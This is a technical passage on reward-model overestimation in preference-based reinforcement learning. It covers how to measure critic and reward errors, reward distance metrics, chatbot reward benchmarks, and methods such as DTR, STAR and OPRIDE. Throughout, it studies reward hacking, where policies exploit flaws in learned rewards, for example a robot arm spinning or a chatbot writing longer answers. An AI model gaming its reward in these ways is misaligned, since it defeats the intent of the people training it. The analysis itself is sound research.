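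If a policy scores higher than a reference policy under the learned reward but lower under the true reward, the learned reward overestimates it relative to that reference, whatever positive factor is used to convert one reward's scale to the other's.

### Whose behaviour to score

The error on the labelled clips shows how well the reward model fits its training data, and the error on held-out clips of the same kind shows whether it has overfitted. Neither shows how accurate the model is on the behaviour of the current policy, which training has steered towards high learned rewards. These errors need to be reported separately, because pooling them can hide a large error on the current policy's behaviour. If 950 held-out trajectories have an average error of zero and the model overestimates each of 50 trajectories from the current policy by 180, the pooled average error is only 9.

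An average of absolute errors hides whether the reward model overestimates or underestimates each kind of behaviour, so signed errors are more informative. For example, errors of +40 on flopping and −40 on hopping have the same average absolute error as +40 on both. The first pair shifts the predicted difference in return by 80 in favour of flopping, while the second leaves it unchanged.

For a chatbot, the prompts can change as well as the policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates these two shifts in its theory because they have different causes and need different fixes. An experimenter can separate them by scoring both the initial and the trained policy on old and new prompts. If overestimation appears only when the policy changes, collecting more varied prompts is unlikely to fix it.

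The uncertainty estimate should also include variation from the whole training process. A hundred rollouts, or recorded runs, of one policy give a precise estimate of the error for that policy, but another random seed could produce a different reward model and policy. A claim about a method therefore needs several complete training runs, each counted as one observation.

### Separating the critic's error from the reward model's

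Value overestimation can come from the critic, the reward model or both. Rollouts can separate the two errors:

1. Freeze the policy, the critic and the reward model, and pick starting states from those the policy visits.
2. In each state, let the policy choose an action and record the critic's prediction, Q.
3. Continue with the same policy, and add up the discounted learned rewards (Ĝ) and the discounted true rewards (G) along the same trajectory.
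4. Convert Q and Ĝ to the true scale, and average Q − Ĝ and Ĝ − G over many starts.

The average of Q − Ĝ is the critic's error, and the average of Ĝ − G is the reward model's error. Suppose that, after conversion, Q averages 60, the learned return Ĝ averages 52 and the true return G averages 40. The critic then adds 8 to the overestimate and the reward model adds 12. The two errors can also cancel. If Q and the true return both average 45 while the learned return averages 60, the critic is 15 too low and the reward model is 15 too high, so Q matches the true return on average.

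For STAR, Bai and colleagues compare the critic's value estimates directly with the true return, so their measurements can't show how much of the overestimation comes from each source.

Several measurement details can make a critic appear to overestimate returns when it does not. With γ = 0.99, rewards beyond step 100 still carry about 37% of the total weight in an endless run, so a short rollout understates the return. Some critics, such as Soft Actor-Critic's, include a bonus for varied actions in their predictions, and the rollout return has to include the same bonus. In preference learning, the reward model changes after each labelling session, and a critic trained on the old rewards may need time to catch up. Critic error measured straight after a session will include that lag.

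Adding a constant to the learned reward at every step raises Q and Ĝ equally, so it cancels out of the critic's error. But it builds up over the run in the reward model's error, so the conversion has to correct for it at each step. An offset fitted to whole-episode totals would be wrong for discounted returns.

### Accurate labels, wrong behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured both learned and true returns on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot spoons food into a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

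The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded 324 trajectories from it, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones so that the trajectories ranged from excellent to very poor. A scripted labeller compared every pair, producing 52,326 labels. Another 60 trajectories supplied 1,770 test pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. Each policy result is an average over three seeds.

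| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned return, new policy | 45.0 | 277 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, expert | 3.4 | 124 | 10.3 |
| True return, new policy | −42.7 | −27 | −47 |
| True return, expert | −5.6 | 129 | 248 |
| Success rate, new policy | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, expert | 83% | 99% | 97% |

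In all three tasks, the new policy scores higher than the expert under the learned reward but far lower under the true reward. This reversal shows overestimation regardless of how the two rewards are scaled. A failure to learn can't explain the new policy's low true return, because it earned more learned reward than the expert.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly scored an arm that only folded below one that reached the target. However, fast joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the labelled data, and the new policy moved the joints much faster than any labelled trajectory had. In Feeding, nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon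 towards the back of the person's head. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles.

Tien and colleagues then looked for causes. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the Reacher policy. This didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. When they hid the information about the food from the reward model in another test, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. The missing information harmed the reward model rather than the policy's ability to do the task, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

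More labels didn't reliably improve the policy. In Reacher, increasing the number of labels from 7,140 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%, but the new policy's true return fell from −11.9 to −42.7. In experiments with labelling errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

With a simulated cheetah and 52,326 labels, the policy trained on the learned reward again did badly, with a true return of 1,237 against the expert's 3,447. But this time the expert also scored higher on the learned reward, with 816 against the trained policy's 191. The reward model had ranked the two policies correctly, and the training algorithm had failed to find good behaviour. A researcher who looked only at true returns would have blamed the reward model.

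These experiments show that the failure can happen but not how often, because the researchers chose the three main tasks for exhibiting it. The labels also came from a fixed set of trajectories, so they include no comparisons involving the spinning arm. In a simple maze task, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) found that a policy trained on a reward learned from preferences did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

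### Why accuracy misses the error

Label accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model picks the preferred clip. If the model wrongly ranks spinning above everything else, and spinning makes up 1% of the test clips, only about 2% of random pairs include a spinning clip, so the model can still reach 98% accuracy. If no test clip shows spinning, the mistake doesn't lower accuracy at all.

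The test pairs in Tien and colleagues' study were also fairly easy. If the six levels of random action were equally common, about five pairs in six compared trajectories from different levels, whose returns tend to differ widely. A reward model can rank a competent robot above a flailing one without having learned exactly what makes the robot competent.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two responses' rewards. A reward model that scores the better response 0.1 higher and one that scores it 10 higher both rank the pair correctly, but a policy will respond very differently to the two models.

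Low accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model is bad. If the true rewards of the two options in each comparison differ by 1 and labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a perfect reward model will agree with only 73% of the labels. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* reports that reward models for chatbots often peak at 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out labels. It also argues that developers tend to assume a higher reward score means a better chatbot, without showing that the two are correlated.

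A reward model with a low average error, like one with high accuracy, can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that one behaviour makes up 0.1% of the data, that the reward model overrates it by 10, and that every other score is exact. The average absolute error is only 0.01. Yet a policy that always chooses the highest learned reward may choose this behaviour and get almost 10 less true reward than the best policy. This difference is called regret.

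More generally, let E be the average absolute error, and suppose every behaviour makes up at least a share q of the data. The regret from choosing the highest-scoring behaviour is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best one plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Together those two errors can't exceed E/q, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{E}{q}$$

In the example this limit is 0.01/0.001, or 10. If every behaviour made up at least 10% of the data, the same average error would limit regret to 0.1. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that, in the general case, low training error does not guarantee low regret, so an error figure means little unless the data's coverage of behaviours is reported with it.

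A KL penalty of weight b may not help, because the best policy multiplies each behaviour's reference probability by e^(R/b). If the reference matches the data, all true rewards are equal and b is 1, the overrated behaviour's probability rises from 0.1% to 96%. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies such reweighting in a simplified mathematical setting. It evaluates reward models by the true reward of the policies they lead to, and finds that the loss depends on the shape of the reward near its maximum. Average error on reference data, even when the score is perfect, therefore doesn't cover the region to which training moves the policy.

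### Distances between reward functions

Training a policy and measuring its true return takes a lot of computation, and the result can make a bad learned reward look good or a good one look bad. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the reward looks correct until the way to A is blocked and the agent goes to C instead of B. They propose a measure called EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

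Two reward functions can look different and still favour the same behaviour. One may be a multiple of the other, or they may differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number. The agent gains reward by moving to a state with a higher Φ and pays it back later, so the best policy stays the same. To cancel any shaping, EPIC first calculates M(s), the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random state. It then replaces each reward with

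$$R(s,a,s') - M(s) + \gamma\left(M(s') - \bar{M}\right)$$

where M̄ is the average of M over random states. The last step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

so it is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K measures coverage, and is 10 if an optimal policy for the true or learned reward makes some transition ten times as often as it appears in the chosen set. Suppose every step's true reward is +1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1, so returns lie between −100 and 100. The bound is 16 at a distance of 0.01, but at 0.125 it is 200, the full range of returns.

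The maze experiment showed that the choice of transitions matters a great deal. It measured distances from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both. It also included a specially designed reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where Mirage is higher than at the goal.

| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
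|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The random policy rarely came near the false goal and the expert almost never did, so Mirage looked better than the reward learned from preferences on their transitions, and the problem showed up only on transitions from the mixture.

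Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal in Feeding. A reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from error-free labels when the two were compared on the labelled behaviour (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour the policies produced in training (0.164 against 0.130).

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards, when what matters is how much of the achievable return a policy loses. If the best and worst policies differ by only 10, a regret limit of 16 rules nothing out. Their STARC distances come with a guarantee in the right units. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The amount of true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is then at most

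$$U \times (\text{best return} - \text{worst return}) \times d$$

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower limit means that a large distance always implies a substantial loss for some pair of policies. The theorems do not say that U is small, so a distance of 0.1 isn't a 10% loss.

One way to calculate a STARC distance is to replace each reward with the advantage of the action under a fixed policy, such as a random one. The advantage is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The method then divides each set of advantages by its overall size and measures how far apart the two sets are.

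On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In the larger Reacher environment, sampling error made the estimates less accurate. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped but equivalent version was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reverse of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that this order is still correct, so the estimates can rank reward functions even though their sizes are unreliable.

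Both distances are symmetric in the two reward functions, so neither can show which behaviours a reward model overrates. They are useful for screening out bad reward models, but finding overestimation requires measuring signed errors on particular behaviours.

### Which tests predict a good chatbot?

Language-model developers mostly choose reward models by their benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased prompts from real users. In five of the six categories, the reward model must score the one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

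The sixth category, Ties, tests the size of the gaps between scores. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and "red" and "green" are equally right. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it gives red 5, green 3 and a wrong answer 2.5, the order is right, but a policy would gain four times as much reward by switching from green to red as by switching from the wrong answer to green. Ties is one of the few benchmark tests that would detect an arbitrary preference between equally good answers.

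Malik and colleagues report that benchmark scores correlated strongly with results when the reward model was used to pick the best of several responses. For training a policy, the scores were helpful but not sufficient. Results could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language model, so the highest-scoring reward model wasn't always the best choice. A likely reason is that a fixed set of responses stays close to the text the reward model was trained on, while training moves the policy away from it.

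*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a series of reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. The largest led to the highest style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark. But reward models that scored higher on the original RewardBench didn't always produce better chatbots, and how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, where the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

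Both results suggest that a static benchmark is useful for rejecting weak reward models but less useful for choosing among strong ones, though the evidence is still limited. To make the final choice, a developer can train a small policy on each candidate and have people compare the policies' outputs.

### When there is no true reward

The critic's error can be measured without the true reward, because Q and Ĝ both use the learned reward. Rollouts can therefore show that a critic is too optimistic even when nobody can write down the task's true reward.

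A few well-chosen human comparisons can also reveal overestimation. Suppose a developer asks people to judge 50 pairs for which the reward model gives the trained policy's response a 99% chance of winning. If that is right, people should reject the policy's response in about one pair out of 100. Ten rejections out of 50 would be strong evidence that the reward model overrates the trained policy's responses, although it wouldn't measure the average error over all responses.

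Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models learned with different methods or from different datasets. If several of them are similar, they are more likely to be right, since they were learned separately. As with ensembles, though, models trained on the same biased labels will also agree.

Researchers can also measure how far the policy has moved from the labelled behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell labelled steps from the new policy's steps, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two, summed over both directions. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model had all the relevant inputs and 45.7 when the researchers hid the food from it. But the measure isn't reliable. In Reacher with the largest dataset, noisy labels led to a slightly smaller shift than error-free ones, at 6.7 against 7.4. A large shift shows that the reward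 model is scoring unfamiliar behaviour, which could be good or bad.

A developer can then find out which inputs produce the learned reward. Tien and colleagues calculated how much the learned reward would change with a small change in each input. For the Reacher arm, a small change in joint speed had only a slight effect, but the speed varied so much while the arm spun that it added a lot of reward. Someone who knows the task can see that speed shouldn't be rewarded, even without a formula for the true reward.

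## Training a control policy on an inflated reward

A robot can start to act wrongly long before it reaches a state that its reward model overrates. The critic predicts future reward, so the error also inflates its value estimates for earlier states, and the policy changes its actions there.

### How the error reaches earlier actions

Suppose Hopper can make one of two movements. One keeps it hopping and has a discounted return of 20. The other leads to a flop 50 steps later and has a discounted return of 19.5. The reward model scores every step correctly except the flop, whose reward it overestimates by 1.

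The critic's target for each step includes its discounted prediction for the next, so the error spreads to earlier steps. When the critic first trains on the flop, only its prediction for that step rises, by 1. As it trains on earlier steps, its prediction rises by 0.99 for the step before the flop and by about 0.98 for the step before that. Fifty steps back, the error is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The critic now predicts 20.1 for the movement that leads to the flop and 20 for hopping, so the policy chooses the flop. The reward model made no mistake at the point where the robot's behaviour changed, so checking the rewards there would not reveal the error.

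If a critic overestimates an action's value when the reward itself is accurate, the policy tries the action, receives less reward than predicted, and the critic's estimate falls. Experience doesn't correct an inflated reward in this way, because the policy receives that reward every time it takes the action. More experience only makes the critic predict the inflated total more accurately.

A biased reward can also undo earlier learning. After PEBBLE's exploration phase, the robot keeps its policy but starts preference learning with a new critic. Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at this point when 30% of the labels were wrong. They attribute the drop to the new critic, which learned from a biased reward model and steered the policy away from what it had learned while exploring.

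### Small errors that add up

If a reward model is wrong by at most δ at every step, the resulting error in a policy's value can't exceed

$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.5 at γ = 0.9, 5 at γ = 0.99 and 50 at γ = 0.999. A higher γ gives later rewards more weight, which makes the policy more sensitive to small errors in reward.

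The limit also holds if δ is the average size of the error over the steps the policy visits, with later steps weighted less according to the discount. An average over stored data does not guarantee the limit. An excess of 5 on 1% of the stored steps averages only 0.05, but with a discount of 0.99, a policy that learns to stay in those states has a value error of 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500.

Errors of the same size can also have very different effects. Suppose the robot can hop or shuffle indefinitely, and the true reward per step is 0.50 for hopping and 0.47 for shuffling. With γ = 0.99, the true discounted return is 50 for hopping and 47 for shuffling.

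| Behaviour | True value | Value if every step gets 0.05 too much | Value if only shuffling gets 0.05 too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Shuffling | 47 | 52 | 52 |

Both faulty rewards overestimate the value of shuffling by 5. The uniform excess leaves hopping 3 ahead, so the best policy stays the same. The local excess puts shuffling 2 ahead, so a policy that maximizes that reward loses 3 in true value.

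A uniform excess in the reward is harmless only if all behaviours last equally long. In the grid world from the first section, adding a constant to every step meant that the agent earned more reward by never reaching the goal. A constant may also affect exploration, since a new critic's predictions usually start near zero. If every reward is high, actions the robot has already tried will at first look better than those it hasn't.

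### Why a second critic doesn't remove the error

Many control algorithms reduce value overestimation by training two critics and using the lower prediction. In TD3, a 2018 algorithm on which several preference-learning methods build, the target for both critics is

$$\hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \min\left[Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\right]$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there, with a little noise added. This helps when the critics make different mistakes. If each one is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance, the lower prediction is too high only when both are, and it is 0.5 too low on average.

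But the learned reward r̂ is added outside the minimum, so both critics are trained on the same inflated reward. Suppose the critics in the example above also have these ±1 errors. The lower of their two predictions then averages 49.5 for hopping and 51.5 for shuffling, so the policy still tends to shuffle. Adding a third or fourth critic would lower both numbers without changing their order.

Reward errors and critic errors also enter training at different points. The critic predicts values for any action the policy proposes, including actions the robot has never tried in that state, and its predictions for those actions can be far too high. The reward model scores only the steps in the stored experience. Methods that avoid querying the critic on untried actions therefore remove a major source of critic error, but they do not correct inflated rewards on stored steps.

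### A path that no one recorded

The difference matters most in offline learning, where the policy trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Training with a critic can still produce behaviour better than any single recording by joining the start of one to the end of another, which is called trajectory stitching. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a small example to explain how stitching can become a weakness when the reward is inflated.

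An agent starts in state s1 or s2, moves to s3 or s4, and finishes in s5 or s6. Each possible step has a true reward and a learned one.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| s1 to s3 | 2 | 2 |
| s3 to s5 | 2 | 2 |
| s1 to s4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| s2 to s4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| s4 to s5 | 2 | 3 |
| s4 to s6 | 1 | 1.5 |

The dataset contains four paths, and splicing two of them together can make a fifth. The example has no discounting, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

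| Path | In the dataset? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s3, s5 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| s1, s4, s6 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| s2, s4, s5 | Yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| s2, s4, s6 | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| s1, s4, s5 | No | 3 | 4.5 |

The labeller prefers s2–s4–s5 to s1–s3–s5 and s1–s4–s6, and prefers s1–s3–s5 to s1–s4–s6 and s2–s4–s6. The learned returns agree with all four labels, so the reward model is 100% accurate on them.

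Suppose the agent starts in s1. The critic computes values backwards from the end. In s4, the best move is to s5, with a learned reward of 3, so going from s1 to s4 appears to be worth 1.5 + 3 = 4.5. Going from s1 to s3 appears to be worth 2 + 2 = 4. The agent chooses s4 and earns a true return of 3, although the dataset contains a path from s1 that earns 4.

Tu and colleagues attribute this failure to the step from s4 to s5, which the model overrates by 1. That error alone would only produce a tie, since 1 + 3 is also 4. The model also overrates the step from s1 to s4 by 0.5, which breaks the tie. Neither error changes the order of the recorded paths, partly because the model underrates the step from s2 to s4 by 0.5, which offsets half of the excess on the next step. The spliced path includes the step from s4 to s5 but not the one from s2 to s4, so it lacks this offset.

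The usual caution about untried actions doesn't help here, because the dataset contains both the step from s1 to s4 and the step from s4 to s5, and only their combination is new.

### Staying close to recorded paths

In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR) combines a critic with a decision transformer, which is a sequence model. During training, the transformer receives the current state and the total learned reward remaining in the recording, and learns to predict the recorded action. After training, a user can specify a high return, and the transformer produces the kind of action that preceded high returns in the data. From s1, the recorded paths have learned returns of 4 through s3 and 3 through s4, so specifying a return of 4 leads to s3, the correct choice.

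This works because preference labels constrain the total reward of recorded behaviour more directly than that of paths spliced together from pieces of it. It can still fail if the reward model overrates a whole recorded path. The transformer also misses useful splices. If the step from s4 to s5 really were worth 3.5, the spliced path would be the best one from s1, and pure imitation would not find it.

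DTR trains the policy to minimise its imitation error minus λ times the critic's prediction. The weight λ starts at zero and grows linearly with the number of training steps, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and only later favours actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's training target also sums the learned rewards over a stretch of a recording before using the critic's own prediction, which leaves fewer points where the target can switch from one recording to another.

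After training, the critic still has considerable influence over which actions the policy takes. DTR conditions the transformer on five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the dataset, and takes whichever of the five resulting actions the critic rates highest. It can therefore still choose an overrated action if the transformer produces it for one of the five targets.

DTR also changes how several reward models combine their scores. Tu and colleagues found that the raw rewards barely differed between states, which gave the policy little to learn from. Averaging the models' scores and then stretching the result to a standard range enlarged the differences, but it also enlarged the errors, especially overestimates. DTR instead normalises each model's scores before averaging them, so disagreement between the models weakens the reward. If normalising gives each model's scores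 a standard deviation of 1, the average of two models' scores also has a standard deviation of 1 when they agree perfectly, but only 0.71 when their scores are uncorrelated.

The main experiments used preference labels from crowd workers for simulated walking robots and a simulated hand. The scores below are averages over nine walking datasets and six hand datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

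| Method | How it chooses actions | Walking | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pb-IQL | Critic | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Pb-DT | Decision transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Pb-QT | Both | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| DTR | Both, with a growing weight on the critic | 82.9 | 49.1 |

Pure imitation did worse than the critic on the walking tasks, so avoiding splices altogether did more harm than good there. Combining the two did better than either alone on walking, and DTR did best of the four methods on both sets of tasks. Keeping the critic's weight constant reduced DTR's walking average from 82.9 to 79.6, and leaving out reward normalisation reduced it to 80.3. With the true reward, normalising made performance significantly worse, so it seems to compensate for poor learned rewards rather than improve training in general.

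Tu and colleagues compare DTR mainly with FTB, a method that generates improved trajectories and imitates them. DTR's walking average is 7.1% higher than FTB's 77.4, but nearly 60% of the total difference comes from a single Hopper dataset, where DTR scored 90.7 and FTB 61.9. The FTB scores also come from FTB's own paper rather than from a new run under the same conditions. (The paper claims an 11.0% advantage for DTR's best results, although the averages it reports give 9.9%.)

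These results fit the explanation that bad splices were hurting earlier methods, but they don't confirm it, because the main tests report returns, not how often each policy followed an unrecorded combination that the reward model overrated. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't confirm the explanation either, because it applies to an algorithm that, unlike DTR, plans for the least favourable reward consistent with the labels.

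### STAR: soft labels and a cautious critic

STAR tries to reduce both kinds of error. It uses soft labels, which count each clear win as 0.95, to limit the gaps between the reward model's predictions. It also trains an extra critic that learns only from actions in the stored experience. Bai and colleagues build STAR on PEBBLE, so the robot keeps collecting experience and labels during training.

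For tasks with a small set of possible actions, the cautious critic's target uses the highest prediction among the actions the agent has tried in the next state, whereas an ordinary critic considers every possible action. Bai and colleagues prove that the cautious critic's final estimates never exceed the ordinary critic's, and that the two are equal if the stored experience covers every action in every state.

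Both estimates use the learned reward, so the cautious one can still be far above the true return. For example, the dataset includes every step in the spliced path, so this critic would also value the move from s1 to s4 at 4.5.

Robot movements vary continuously, so STAR replaces the maximum with a softer formula:

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{Q/\beta}\right]$$

where the average is over stored actions. (The paper prints the formula slightly differently, but this version has the limits that it describes.) As β approaches zero, the result approaches the highest Q, and as β grows, it approaches the average. If two equally common actions have values of 10 and 6, the formula gives 9.3 at β = 1 and 8.3 at β = 6, the setting in the experiments.

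This version can give much lower values than the maximum. In the splicing example, two of the three recordings that pass through s4 continue to s6. With β = 6, the formula gives s4 a value of about 2.04 instead of 3, so the move from s1 to s4 is worth about 3.5 and the agent correctly prefers s3. But the value is lower because the formula treats the agent as sometimes choosing the worse action in s4, so it would also undervalue a splice whose high score was accurate.

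STAR uses the cautious critic alongside the ordinary one. It turns the cautious critic's predictions into a reference policy that favours actions with higher predicted values, and penalises the main policy for moving away from that reference. The penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence between the two policies, so a large enough prediction from the ordinary critic can outweigh it.

Across six simulated control tasks, STAR averaged 94% of the performance of a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. MRN, the best of the earlier preference-learning methods in the comparison, averaged 70%. In a small test with human labels, 50 comparisons were enough to teach Hopper a backflip.

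Bai and colleagues also removed each part of STAR in turn. The Cheetah Run column shows returns and the other two show success rates.

| Version | Cheetah Run | Window Open | Sweep Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without soft labels | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the cautious critic | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

The cautious critic and soft labels both helped on every task, and the critic helped more on its own than soft labels did. On Cheetah Run, the critic added 118, soft labels added 88, and the two together added 222, so their benefits were almost independent. On Window Open the benefits overlapped, and on Sweep Into they reinforced each other. Softening the labels by as little as 0.01 helped, but too much softening hurt. Tasks with fewer labels benefited from more softening, as we would expect if scarce labels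 cause more overfitting.

The offline evidence for STAR is weaker than Bai and colleagues claim in their summary. They claim a 29.7% improvement over the best existing methods, but STAR averaged 58.7 against 55.9 for DTR on maze tasks, and 91.5 against 88.7 on walking tasks, gains of about 5% and 3%. On robot-arm tasks, another method, IPL, did slightly better than STAR. STAR's offline scores are also identical to those Bai and colleagues published in 2024 for SEER, which uses the same two ideas, so they aren't independent evidence for STAR.

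### What the Cheetah Run measurement includes

STAR is one of the few papers that measured value overestimation directly. During training on Cheetah Run, it compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the discounted true reward that the current policy went on to earn. SURF's critic overestimated by 32%, MRN's by 25% and STAR's by 7%.

Bai and colleagues attribute this improvement to the cautious critic. But the measurement combines the critic's error with the reward model's, and part of the improvement may come from STAR's soft labels, which change the learned reward.

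Another problem is that the critic's predictions and the return are in different units. The predictions are in units of learned reward, which lies between −1 and 1 at each step, while the return is in units of the simulator's reward, which goes up to about 1. The paper describes no step that puts them on a common scale. In a separate test, it does normalise the learned reward to compare it with the true reward over time, and the learned reward follows the true reward more closely with soft labels than without them.

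Suppose a policy truly earns 0.5 per step, which gives it a value of 50 at γ = 0.99. If the reward model adds a constant 0.16 to every step, a perfectly accurate critic trained on that reward predicts 66, which is 32% too high. Cheetah Run's episodes all have the same length, so the constant wouldn't change the best policy. SURF's figure could therefore come entirely from a harmless constant, or a negative constant could be hiding an even larger error.

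The difference between the methods may still be real, because STAR also earned higher true returns than SURF and MRN on Cheetah Run, as we would expect if its critic were more accurate. But the percentages don't reliably measure how much harmful overestimation each method has, and they come from a single task.

### OPRIDE: trusting distant rewards less

*OPRIDE* trains a group of reward models on different samples of the labels, then trains a separate critic on each reward model. When the reward models score a behaviour differently, their critics usually assign different values to the actions leading to it, which can reveal some reward errors. Two critics trained on one shared reward can't reveal errors in this way.

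In each batch of training data, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor at the steps where the critics' predictions vary most. If the critic predicts a return of 50 from the next state, this adds 49.5 to the current step's target at γ = 0.99, but only 40 at γ = 0.8. The immediate reward stays the same, so the lower discount factor reduces the influence of later rewards without correcting an inflated reward.

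In the splicing example, lowering the discount factor to 0.8 only for the move from s1 to s4 would reduce that move's value from 4.5 to 1.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.9. The agent would then correctly choose s3, with a value of 4. But if the critics also disagreed about s3 and OPRIDE lowered the discount factor there too, the value of moving to s3 would fall to 3.6 and the agent would again choose s4. The method works only if the critics disagree more about the overrated path than about the good one.

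The size of the penalty also depends on the arbitrary constant added to the reward. Raising every learned reward by 0.1 increases a predicted return of 50 to 60 and the penalty from 9.5 to 11.4. With negative returns, a lower discount factor would make an uncertain action look better. OPRIDE's mathematical setting avoids this problem by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Its other component chooses which trajectories people compare. It looks for the pair on which two critics disagree most about the difference in value. If one critic assigns two trajectories values of 10 and 5 and another assigns them 4 and 5, the predicted differences are +5 and −1, so a comparison would be informative. If the second critic's values are instead 4 and −1, both critics predict a difference of 5, so there is no disagreement for a comparison to resolve. The method therefore ignores constant offsets between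 the critics' values, which don't affect the choice of behaviour.

An ablation on seven robot-arm tasks helps separate the two components. Every method had only ten comparisons per task. The baseline is Preference Transformer (PT), whose reward for a step can depend on earlier steps.

| Task | PT | Variable discount with random comparisons | Full OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin picking | 31.9 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
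| Button press over a wall | 58.8 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| Door closing | 65.1 | 72.3 | 94.8 |
| Tap closing | 57.8 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Peg insertion | 16.8 | 13.8 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 82.0 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 8.0 | 28.7 | 78.5 |

The variable discount with random comparisons beat PT on six of the seven tasks and raised the average from about 46 to 58. Adding OPRIDE's choice of comparisons raised it to about 83, roughly twice the gain from the discount. These results don't include OPRIDE's choice of comparisons with an ordinary discount, so the discount may contribute more or less once the labels are informative. Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagreed most, a common approach, gave an average of about 57, no better than random selection.

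Provable Data Sharing, an earlier pessimistic method, averaged about 47 with random comparisons, almost the same as PT. In tests of OPRIDE's lower discount factor from 0.5 to 0.95, values of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well, and performance depended little on the exact choice.

### When a learned reward is worse than none

The same researchers also trained policies on deliberately useless rewards, following earlier evidence that offline learning can succeed even when the reward is wrong. One reward was zero everywhere, and another was the true reward with its sign reversed. Four of the tasks also appear in the main comparison with PT, where each reward was learned from ten preference comparisons.

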